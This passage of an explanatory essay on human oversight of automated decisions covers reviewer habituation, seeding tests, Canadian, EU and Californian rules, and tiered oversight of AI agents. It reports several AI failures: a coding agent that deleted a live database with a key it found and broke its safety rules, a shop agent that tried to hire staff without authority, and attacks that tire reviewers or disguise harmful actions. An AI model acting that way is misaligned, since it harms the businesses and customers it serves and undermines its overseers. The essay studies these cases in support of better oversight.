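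Many users stop reviewing individual actions. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files and found that missing or ineffective user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

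The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises a February 2026 Anthropic study, which found that people supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with about 5% for new users.

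Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to supervising and stepping in when something goes wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the text of the study as republished by The Greek Courier, adds that manual approval was the default, so some users may just have been adjusting the settings to their taste. More frequent interruptions also don't show that users intervene in time.

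Programmers who review finished code from AI agents also become more willing to approve it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 reviewers of public software projects through 11,429 reviews over seven months. The reviewers approved 27.9% of the agents' submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, and wrote 22% fewer comments per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

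Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code also needs fewer comments, and the researchers acknowledge that the agents may have improved. Their figures are a good reason to test reviewers, but without a direct measure of the code's quality, they don't show how many faults the reviewers missed.

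*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out ("approval fatigue") or to show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action. A catch rate measured on honest mistakes would overestimate protection against such attacks.

### Green's argument

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm as well as fail. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 such policies and found that people mostly can't do the oversight they require. He also found that, as a result, the policies make it acceptable for governments to use faulty algorithms without fixing the faults.

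Suppose a welfare agency wants to use a program that wrongly cuts off 5% of claimants. The public would probably object if the program acted alone, so the agency has a caseworker approve every decision, which makes the objection much weaker. If the caseworker has two minutes per case and catches a tenth of the errors, 4.5% of claimants still lose their benefits wrongly. The agency now has less reason to improve the program, and it can blame the caseworker for each mistake. Boeing likewise counted on the 737 MAX's pilots to correct MCAS's errors, and let the system rely on a single sensor.

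Defenders of review can answer that Green's argument applies to bad review, and that organisations can do better. Berg's study of mortgages, which found that involving risk managers cut defaults, supports this. On this view, review works if the reviewer has few cases, enough time, independent information and the authority to refuse, and if someone measures the results.

The evidence for these conditions is uneven. Anthropic's testers did worse as they worked through more prompts, which supports giving reviewers fewer cases. But they caught only about 17% even early in a session, so shortening the queue isn't enough. Independent information probably matters more, as the discovery of Citigroup's $81 trillion entry suggests, because extra time doesn't help a reviewer who has nothing to check the case against. Reviewers also need to be able to refuse in practice as well as formally, because those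 who must justify every refusal to a manager, but never an approval, will learn to approve.

Thorough review costs money, and organisations often automate to save money. Green told the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, in *Green*). If an agency gave every claimant's case half an hour and a separate file, the program might no longer save it money.

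Green's proposal allows for good review. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to provide evidence that their planned oversight works, and to get public approval of both before they start. He and the defenders of review therefore disagree more about what an agency should assume when nobody has tested its review than about whether review can work. Green's position seems safer, given catch rates as low as 5%.

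### Testing reviewers with known errors

An organisation can test its reviewers by seeding, which means adding known errors to their normal work and counting how many they catch. Some airports do this with baggage screeners. The X-ray system occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag, then notifies the screener it was a test.

A bank could test the people who approve its wire transfers as follows:

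1. Collect real past errors, such as an extra zero or a supplier's changed account number, and make similar ones.
2. Add them to the queue at a low rate, without marking them. At one per 100 transfers, the bank needs 20,000 transfers to seed 200 errors.
3. Block the seeded transfers further down the line, so that an approved one can't move any money.
4. Record how many seeded errors the reviewers stop, and how many genuine transfers they stop by mistake.

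Suppose the reviewers catch 60 of the 200. The catch rate is 30%, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with the Wilson formula, is about 24% to 37%. If the bank waited for real errors instead, it would have only about 20 in the same number of transfers. Catching six of them would also give a rate of 30%, but with an interval of about 15% to 52%. The bank might also never discover some of the errors that reviewers missed.

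With the earlier figures for a wire transfer, a perfect reviewer would save $225 per transfer. A reviewer who catches between 24% and 37% of errors saves between $54 and $83, well above the $15 a review costs. So a reviewer who misses most errors can still be worth paying. But the bank shouldn't treat the review as strong protection, because it only lowers the rate of uncaught errors from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,430. To cut the rate by a factor of 100, which is one step in the aircraft severity classes, reviewers would have to catch 99% of errors. To be 95% confident that they do, the bank would need to see them catch about 300 seeded errors in a row.

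The mistaken stops in step 4 matter because a reviewer who refused 30% of all transfers at random would also catch about 30% of the seeded errors. The bank should also measure the catch rate for each kind of error separately. An overall rate of 30% could mean that reviewers catch 55 of 100 wrong amounts but only five of 100 wrong account numbers, in which case the bank needs a better check on account numbers. The bank should also compare catch rates at the start and end of a shift, since Anthropic's testers got much worse within a session.

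Seeded errors can make reviewers look better than they are. One seeded error per 100 transfers is ten times the real error rate in this example, and people find errors more easily when errors are common. Invented errors may also be more obvious than real ones. The bank can reduce the effect of the higher error rate by seeding less often over a longer period, or it can keep seeding permanently, so that errors are always as common in the reviewers' normal work as they were in the test.

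## Rules that tie human involvement to reversibility

Lawmakers who want to reserve serious decisions for people have to define which decisions are serious and how much a person must do for a decision to count as their own. Canada's federal government has detailed rules on the first question, based partly on reversibility. European courts and regulators have gone further on the second, often because an organisation claimed that an employee had made a decision that software had effectively already made.

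### Canada's four levels

Canadian federal departments must assess any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Typical examples are decisions on benefits and visas. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, assigns each system to one of four levels.

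The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the main aims were more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. The table follows the draft of those amendments, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024):

| Level | Likely effects of a decision | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the system |
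|---|---|---|---|
| I | little or none, easily reversible, brief | the system may | Assistant Deputy Minister |
| II | moderate, likely reversible, short-term | the system may | Assistant Deputy Minister |
| III | high, difficult to reverse, potentially ongoing | a person must | Deputy Head, the department's top official |
| IV | very high, irreversible, perpetual | a person must | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

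The 2023 text draws the line between machine and human decisions in the same place, but requires no approval for systems at Levels I and II. The draft also describes people's role in more detail. At the lower two levels, they check the system's quality and can override its decisions. At the upper two, they must review its decisions or recommendations for "accuracy and appropriateness", which is more than the 2023 text required.

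Other duties grow with the level. From Level II upwards, a department must give a detailed explanation to anyone it refuses a benefit or service. It must have at least one outside expert review a system at Levels II and III, and at least two at Level IV.

Like MIT CISR's single measure of risk, these levels are based on the assumption that harm and irreversibility rise together. As a result, none of the four descriptions covers a minor but permanent effect or a grave one that an official can easily correct.

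The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers systems that only give an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation, so a department can't avoid the directive by adding a human. Software that screens résumés for public service jobs is covered even if a manager makes every appointment. The directive doesn't cover a program that checks whether applicants are over 18 if regulations set that age limit, because applying the limit takes no judgement. It also excludes the tax agency, the armed forces and national security systems.

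### How points become a level

Departments don't pick a level by reading the descriptions. They fill in a questionnaire, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out the scoring. There are 65 questions about risk:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
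| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |
| **Total** | **65** | **169** | |

A score of up to 25% of the maximum means Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover how the department manages the risks. A department that earns at least 80% of those points (62 or more) can deduct 15% from its raw risk score.

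Suppose a system has a raw score of 90. That is 53% of 169, so the system is at Level III and a person must make the final decision. If the department has 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which puts the system at Level II, where it may decide alone. The deduction moves any raw score between about 86 and 99 from Level III to Level II.

The deduction also matters at the top of the scale. A raw score of 130 out of 169 is 77%, which puts a system at Level IV and requires approval by a committee of ministers. After the deduction, the score is 65%, and the department's own top official can approve the system. With the deduction, a system needs a raw score of about 150 to reach Level IV.

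There is a reasonable case for the deduction, because a department that checks its data and tests for bias will probably make fewer mistakes, and human review is worth less when mistakes are rarer. But the questions are about whether the department has such measures, which is weaker evidence than a measured error rate. Most of the measures, such as audit trails and privacy safeguards, do nothing to make a wrong decision easier to undo. A good appeals process does, but it is one of many items. Consultation accounts for 10 of the 77 points, so a department can qualify without consulting anyone.

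Irreversibility can't determine the level by itself. The 20 impact questions cover rights, health, income and the environment as well as reversibility and duration, and a system with the worst possible answer to all of them gets 52 points, or 31%, which puts it at Level II. Data questions are worth slightly more than impact questions, and a system with maximum points for data, project and algorithm would reach Level III at 54% with no impact points. Real systems are unlikely to score so unevenly, since grave decisions tend to involve sensitive data. Still, the questionnaire measures the risk of the whole project, and under the directive that result determines whether a person must make the final decision.

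Departments that don't know the answer to a question are told to select the option with the lowest score. This instruction seems plainly wrong for this purpose, because an official who doesn't know whether a harm is reversible will answer as if it were. EASA's rule that the higher level applies in case of doubt is safer.

### Extending a study permit

In November 2025, Canada's immigration department published its assessment of a system for international students who want to stay longer. Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025) describes how it works:

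1. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, checks whether an application is routine and meets the eligibility rules.
2. If it does, the system approves the student's eligibility. If it doesn't, an officer assesses the application from the beginning. The system can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal.
3. In every case, an officer checks for security risks and criminal records, and makes the final decision. The officer can also overturn the system's finding on eligibility.

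The officers don't see the system's rules or its analysis, which the department hopes will stop them from deferring to it.

The raw score was 58, or 34% on the current scale, and the mitigation score was 69 out of 77. The deduction lowers the result to 29%, but both percentages fall within Level II. In an older assessment by Public Services and Procurement Canada, which used a questionnaire with fewer points, the deduction lowered the score from 54 to 46 and also left the level unchanged. The deduction can remove the requirement for a human decision, but it didn't in these two cases.

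Level II would have allowed the study permit system to decide alone, but the department kept an officer on every file and let the system give only answers that favour the applicant. A lender that considered only its own losses would let its system give only refusals.

The department judged the effects to be reversible because a refused student has 90 days to apply again and can ask the Federal Court to review the decision. These remedies can change the record, but they may not put the student back in the same position. An extension took 162 days on average when the department published the assessment, and a student who waits that long for a second answer may miss a term or lose a university place, which a new permit would not restore.

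An officer's signature is also weak evidence of how much the officer decided. Bellissimo Law Group (2026), a Canadian immigration law firm, argues that risk indicators, case summaries and refusal templates shape the reasoning even when a person signs the result. The firm has an interest in the issue because it represents applicants, but the directive's scope is based on much the same view.

### Reversibility and oversight in the AI Act

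The EU's AI Act mentions reversibility in a different place. It puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, which Annex III lists by area and which include hiring, firing, promotion and credit scoring. Under Article 7, the European Commission can add a use in one of these areas if its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is at least as great as that of the uses already listed.

The Commission must weigh eleven criteria, including how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, how autonomous the system is, and whether people can realistically opt out. Another criterion is how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome with the technical means available. Under Article 7, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible.

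That addition covers cases that company schemes miss when they consider only whether someone can restore the record. If software rejects a job applicant because of her age, the employer can restore her application in a minute, but the Commission can't count the rejection as easily reversible, because discrimination violates a fundamental right.

Article 7, though, guides the Commission when it extends a list and has no effect on individual decisions. Its criteria have no weights, so nobody can calculate the result as a Canadian department can. Once a use is on the list, the same rules apply to a temporary change of shifts and to a dismissal, as long as the software for both is high-risk.

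Article 14 contains the rules on human oversight. Developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

Oversight measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

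Most of Article 14 requires that people be able to step in, without requiring them to decide anything. A bank could comply while its software grants or refuses loans under an employee's supervision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing and border control if it would be disproportionate. Separate verification is a stronger check than a bank's maker-checker because the two people work independently.

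Being aware of automation bias also offers little protection if reviewers catch as few errors as some of the experiments suggest. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn lawmakers about the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a human to make up for an algorithm's weakness, as if each would contribute only its strengths. The law professors want rules to specify what the person is there for. Someone who is there to correct errors needs time and independent information, while someone who is there so that a dismissed worker is treated with dignity needs to talk to the worker, and a rule that requires only "oversight" may provide for neither.

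Article 14 and the other high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

### Decisions "based solely" on automation

Until then, the main EU rule is Article 22 of the GDPR, the data protection law that has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person give their view, contest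 the result and get a human to intervene.

Article 22 doesn't mention reversibility, but official guidelines include whether an effect is prolonged or permanent as one of the factors for judging whether it is significant.

People usually exercise their rights to human intervention and to contest a decision after it has been made, so these rights help a customer refused a phone contract more than a tenant who has lost a flat in the meantime.

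The Canadian directive applies to a department whether or not an officer makes the decision, but a European company may take its decision out of Article 22 by putting a person in the process. Companies therefore have a reason to add a person who does very little. The Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes the European guidelines, under which a company can't avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". The guidelines require the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data.

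The final Dutch guidance followed in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that assessors must consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm didn't use. For a loan, this might mean asking why the applicant missed two payments, if the algorithm used only the fact that she missed them.

The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, also deals with token reviewers in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The paper lists several wrong assumptions, including that a decision isn't automated if a human supervises the system, that human operators have the authority to decide, and that they have suitable means to override the system. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* would have organisations assess the reviewers as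 well, including their competence, knowledge and moral character. An organisation can test competence and knowledge, but it is hard to see how it would test moral character.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU considered a case in which one company ran the software and another employed the human involved. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision.

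The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The judges were also concerned that if only the lender's step counted, applicants couldn't find out how the score worked, because the lender didn't know and the agency wouldn't have to tell them.

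The score is a recommendation only if the loan officer's judgement affects the result, and putting an officer at the end of the process doesn't guarantee that. How often officers depart from the score is useful evidence of their influence but, like an approval rate, it doesn't prove that they looked carefully.

### Uber's drivers

Courts in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European base, have looked at human involvement in dismissals. Drivers from Britain and Portugal sued the company there after it accused them of fraud and closed their accounts. Software had flagged unusual patterns in their trips. Uber said that specialists on its risk team investigated each case and that two of them had to agree before it closed an account.

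In March 2021 the district court accepted this explanation and found that the decisions weren't solely automated. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. Uber hadn't shown what the employees knew or what qualified them to judge the cases, and no one had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. The court concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

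The district court was satisfied that employees had taken part in the process, while the appeal court wanted evidence of what they had contributed to the same process. An employer that wants to rely on human review is therefore well advised to record what the reviewer looked at and why they agreed, because it may have to prove this in a dispute.

The drivers' victory also shows how little a right to challenge can restore. The appeal court ordered Uber to explain the logic behind the automated decisions, and a court later imposed €584,000 in penalties because Uber hadn't fully complied. By then the drivers had been fighting the case for about three years, and reopening their accounts couldn't restore the work they had lost in that time.

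### Employment laws that require a person

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 deals with this problem by requiring a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. It covers people who find work through an app, including the self-employed, and member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

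Platforms can still use software for less serious decisions, such as who gets which delivery. They must have enough staff to oversee and evaluate these systems, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override them. The directive also protects staff from dismissal or other punishment for overriding the systems. Few rules include this protection, and it probably matters more than additional training.

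Under the directive, workers can ask for an explanation of a decision and then for a review, and the platform must answer the request for review in writing within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation if the decision can't be undone.

Its main rule treats a suspension like a termination, although a suspension is usually much easier to reverse. Suppose a passenger reports at three in the morning that a driver is drunk. The rule requires the platform to have someone awake to suspend him. A large company can afford this, and the delay may be only a few minutes. But a rule based on reversibility might have let software suspend the driver for an hour, as long as a person decided what happened next and the platform paid him for the hour if the report was false.

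British regulators have found that many employers don't realise how much they have automated. It also matters under UK law whether human involvement is "meaningful", and *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives an example from hiring. A tool scores candidates' answers, then a recruiter reviews all the scores and profiles, looks at other material such as CVs, and decides whether each candidate proceeds. This counts as meaningful only if the recruiter does it for every candidate, including those with low scores.

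That last condition is hard to meet. If 1,000 people apply and a recruiter carefully reads the 100 applications with the best scores, software alone has rejected the other 900. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and concluded that many employers with automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions. Thirty employers are too few to estimate how common this is, but it is easy to overlook, because a recruiter who reads applications all day feels involved in the process.

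California adopted a law in September 2026 against firing people by AI alone. As with the GDPR, the law's effect depends largely on what "alone" means. An earlier bill, SB 7, would have prevented employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they relied primarily on one, a human reviewer would have had to collect and consider other information, such as the worker's personnel file, a manager's evaluation or interviews with witnesses. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025, arguing that it was too broad.

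California's privacy regulations already define human involvement. They cover large businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring and firing, and those businesses must comply from January 2027. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. As in Europe, a business that meets this standard falls outside the rules on automated decisions, which gives businesses an incentive to overstate human involvement.

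Suppose a delivery platform's software recommends closing 60 couriers' accounts for fraud, and a manager confirms all 60 in half an hour after reading a one-line summary of each. The manager has formally made every decision but has looked only at the software's output, so the process meets neither California's definition nor the European guidelines on the GDPR. If the manager instead reads each courier's delivery records and calls them before deciding, at 20 minutes per case, the work takes 20 hours. The platform would then have a good claim to real human involvement under all of these rules, though none sets a minimum share of wrongful closures that the manager must catch.

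## Applying the tiers to AI-assisted management decisions

Employment law requires human involvement in some decisions about workers. Managers also use AI to order stock, set prices and deal with suppliers, and companies mostly decide for themselves how much of that work to leave to it. The questions about consequence and reversibility apply to all of these decisions, but the answers depend on whether anyone can undo an AI agent's actions and whether the agent stays within its tier.

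### What managers delegate

Recent figures on AI in personnel decisions come largely from careers websites, which have a reason to publish striking numbers. *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (2026) reports a July survey by ResumeTemplates.com of 1,000 American managers at companies with more than 500 employees. The survey found that 59% used AI to help decide whom to lay off, and 58% to help decide whom to fire. Two in five had let AI make a layoff decision with no human review. About a third of those who used AI for layoffs had it weigh workers' sick days or medical leave.

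Every manager in that survey already used AI at work, so the percentages don't apply to managers in general. "Help decide" is also vague, since it could mean asking a chatbot to summarise a worker's appraisals or following its ranking of a whole department.

In a May survey, 65% of hiring managers said that AI automatically rejects applicants before a person reviews them, according to *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) from WICPA, a Wisconsin accountants' association. In a 2025 Resume Builder survey reported by HR Dive, only 32% of managers who used AI to manage people had received formal training in doing so ethically.

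### Tiers in published guidance

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority revised its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework separates the impact of an error from its likelihood. Reversibility, the agent's access to sensitive data and the task's tolerance for error count towards impact. The agent's autonomy, the complexity of its tasks and its contact with untrusted websites count towards likelihood, which the simple three-tier rule leaves out.

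In one of IMDA's examples, an agent can reschedule a meeting it scheduled wrongly, but an e-mail sent outside the company is harder to take back. IMDA adds that a change may be hard to reverse if it creates obligations, as a sale or contract does.

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual ones, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. Reviewing unusual actions can catch mistakes in decisions that normally belong in a low tier.

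Dayos, a Singapore software company in one of IMDA's case studies, scored each type of IT request by three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then set up three tiers:

- An agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets. The employee who made the request confirms the result, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.
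- For another 30%, such as failed connections between programs, the agent finds the likely cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve.
- The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and updates to live systems.

Dayos describes everything in its lowest tier as fully reversible, but that tier includes requests for access. An administrator can withdraw access in seconds, but this doesn't undo the disclosure if an employee has already read, for example, the salary file, and the next audit may be two weeks away. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rates.

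AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends enforcing its three tiers at a gateway between the agent and the systems it uses, so that the check comes before the action. It also recommends a time limit on each approval, after which the request goes to someone else or the system falls back on a safe default. IMDA suggests refusing the action by default when no supervisor is reachable. That is sensible for a payment, but a grocer whose software can't reorder milk over a long weekend may run out.

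### Eight decisions

The table applies the tiers to eight common decisions. "Automatic" means the software acts alone within hard limits. "A person decides" means the software may supply facts and forecasts but doesn't recommend an outcome. The ratings are judgements about typical cases.

| Decision | Harm if wrong | Who bears it | Way back | Time to intervene | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift swap that both workers want | a shift without qualified cover | colleagues, customers | swap back | until the shift starts | automatic |
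| Stock order | unsold goods or empty shelves | the company | cancel, return or sell at a discount | until the supplier ships, often hours | automatic up to a spending limit |
| Refund | $40 wrongly paid or refused | the company or the customer | ask for it back, or pay it later | days or weeks | automatic, with a cumulative limit |
| Price change | sales at a loss, or customers who pay too much | the company or customers | a new price for later sales, refunds for some earlier ones | minutes or hours | supervision, within price limits |
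| Supplier contract | years of bad terms | mainly the company | renegotiate or pay to leave | until signature | prior approval |
| Hiring shortlist | a good applicant rejected | mainly the applicant | reopen the application | until someone else gets the job | prior approval, including for rejections |
| Dismissal | lost income, perhaps a lost home | the worker and their family | reinstatement or compensation, both partial | until the worker gets notice | a person decides |
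| Plant closure | hundreds of lost jobs | workers, suppliers, the town | start again almost from nothing | months, but harm begins at the announcement | a person decides |

The shift swap is easy because both workers know their own circumstances and have agreed, so the software only has to check qualifications and rest periods. Moving a worker from Tuesday to Saturday without asking her changes the rota in the same way, but she may have to find childcare or miss a funeral. That change needs prior approval, and the worker is the best person to give it.

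Hard limits on price changes reduce the loss from a single error, but they can allow a large gradual rise. If software prices a $40 kettle at $4 and 500 people buy one before anyone notices, the company forgoes $18,000. With a 20% limit on daily changes, the price can't fall below $32 that day, and the company forgoes at most $4,000 on 500 sales. But the same limit allows a rise of 1% every day, which compounds to 35% in a month. IMDA warns that pricing agents at different companies could observe one another and converge on higher prices without any instruction to collude. The company would see only healthy profits, so a person should watch the price trend as well as individual changes.

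Supplier contracts vary more than the decisions in any other row. Ordering 200 boxes under an existing agreement is effectively a stock order. For a new agreement, an agent can do much of the negotiating. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bought and sold real goods for the company's staff without asking them to approve the deals. But trading second-hand goods among colleagues is a low-stakes test, and a three-year contract binds the company long after the negotiation ends. Human approval can wait until just before signature, since neither side is bound until then, so the company keeps most of the time the agent saves.

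The shortlist is the most disputed case. Rejecting one applicant does much less harm than dismissing one worker, and most applicants can apply elsewhere. But applying elsewhere helps little if other employers use the same model and it makes the same mistake each time. The employer also rarely learns that it rejected the wrong person. X0PA, a recruitment software company described in IMDA's framework, keeps people involved in both the shortlist and the final selection, and trains them to expect errors about applicants with unusual careers.

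Reading 900 rejected applications for ten minutes each takes 150 hours, which many employers won't pay for. A partial remedy is to read 100 of them, chosen at random. If five of those applicants belonged on the shortlist, the software probably rejected about 45 who did, though the true number could be between about 20 and 100. The employer would then know whether to fix the software, but nobody would have read the other 800 applications.

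A machine might dismiss people more fairly than a prejudiced manager does, but it can also miss what only the worker can explain. Software that ranks employees by attendance, for example, can't detect that a worker was absent because her supervisor told her to stay at home. A manager can find this out by talking to her before deciding.

The plant closure shows why the time available to intervene isn't enough to set the tier. The company may have six months before it sells the machines, but good workers start looking for other jobs on the day of the announcement, and customers start looking for other suppliers. Software can still help a board by estimating what it would cost to close the plant, sell it or run one shift instead of two.

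### How many agent actions are irreversible

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a February 2026 study by Anthropic, contains rare data on what AI agents do. Anthropic analyzed about a million tool calls, the individual steps in which an agent uses software, from customers who build products on its models. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way.

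Requiring prior approval for every irreversible action seems practical on these figures, since it would interrupt fewer than one step in a hundred. It would interrupt a larger share of whole tasks, which are what a manager cares about. If each step had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a 50-step task would have a 33% chance of including at least one irreversible step. Irreversible steps probably cluster in certain tasks, which would make the share of tasks interrupted lower.

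A step can also look reversible on its own but be irreversible as part of a sequence. Reading a customer's file and drafting a message change nothing, but an agent that then sends the message with the file attached has disclosed private data. Anthropic couldn't link individual steps into sequences.

Claude, Anthropic's own model, made the classifications. Researchers checked a sample and found that Claude had sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67% of steps) than in the simplest ones (87%).

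About half the steps were in software engineering, where someone can usually test the result and restore an earlier version. Customer service, sales and finance each made up only a few per cent. The share of irreversible actions may rise as more managers use agents, because a sales agent is more likely than a programming agent to need to write to customers and make commitments.

### An AI shopkeeper

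Anthropic has also let its models run a small but real business. *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of the experiment, in which an agent called Claudius sold snacks and other goods to the company's staff. Claudius had lost money in the first phase, partly by selling tungsten cubes below cost to employees who talked it into discounts.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a stock system that always showed what each item had cost. It also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A person still handled every purchase from suppliers, because Claudius had no access to a payment system. In most weeks, the business no longer lost money. Anthropic considers the compulsory checks one of the most effective changes, but it made several during the experiment, so the results can't show how much each contributed.

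Anthropic then added a second agent as chief executive and required its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the shop gave away half as many items. But the chief executive approved almost 90% of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started making money in spite of its chief executive. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses, so the chief executive was a poor check on Claudius.

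The most instructive mistake began when an employee asked for a contract to fix the price of onions for delivery in January. The chief executive proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, or $260, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. Claudius also tried to recruit an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum.

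A hard limit on the kinds of contract the agent may make would have stopped the onion contract. A spending limit would not have, nor would a tier based only on the size of the possible loss. The shop shows that an agent's decision can fall under a law that nobody considered when setting the tiers. It doesn't measure how often a current agent would fail with ordinary customers, because the staff were trying to trick Claudius for fun and the models date from 2025.

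### A deleted database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and customer records. On 24 April 2026 a programming agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of that software when it had a problem with a password or similar credential. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting storage at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It used a digital key it had found in an unrelated file. The storage held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

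PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, but the agent's access key let it break them. Railway employee Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The key gave access to everything in the customer's account, though Railway also offered keys limited to a single project. Railway waited 48 hours before erasing storage that a person deleted on its website, but erased it at once when a program sent the same command directly. The ordinary backups appeared to be erased too.

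Railway had separate disaster backups and restored the data. Abdelwahab writes that the customer got everything back, but an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) mentions significant data loss and a 30-hour outage. Even a full recovery would have come too late for the rental companies that couldn't find a booking while the customer stood at the desk.

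### Undo, staging and delay

Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) reports that by 1 May the 48-hour delay also applied to commands from programs. Such a delay is the simplest way to make an agent's action more reversible. It works well for a deleted database, because the website stops working and someone soon notices, but less well for an archive that nobody opens until the annual audit.

Staging holds an action back until someone releases it. In a system called Cordon, the agent works on a copy of the company's data, and its outgoing messages and payments wait in an outbox while the system checks them. A manager could review 30 e-mails to suppliers together and notice that they all give the wrong delivery address. But an agent can't negotiate with a supplier while its first e-mail is still in the outbox, so staging only works until the agent needs a reply.

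If the action has already taken effect, the agent needs a way to reverse it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines an action as reversible if a second action can restore the world to its earlier state. Renaming a file meets this definition. Many business actions don't, and allow only a compensating action, such as a cancellation that costs $30 or an apology for a message sent to the wrong person.

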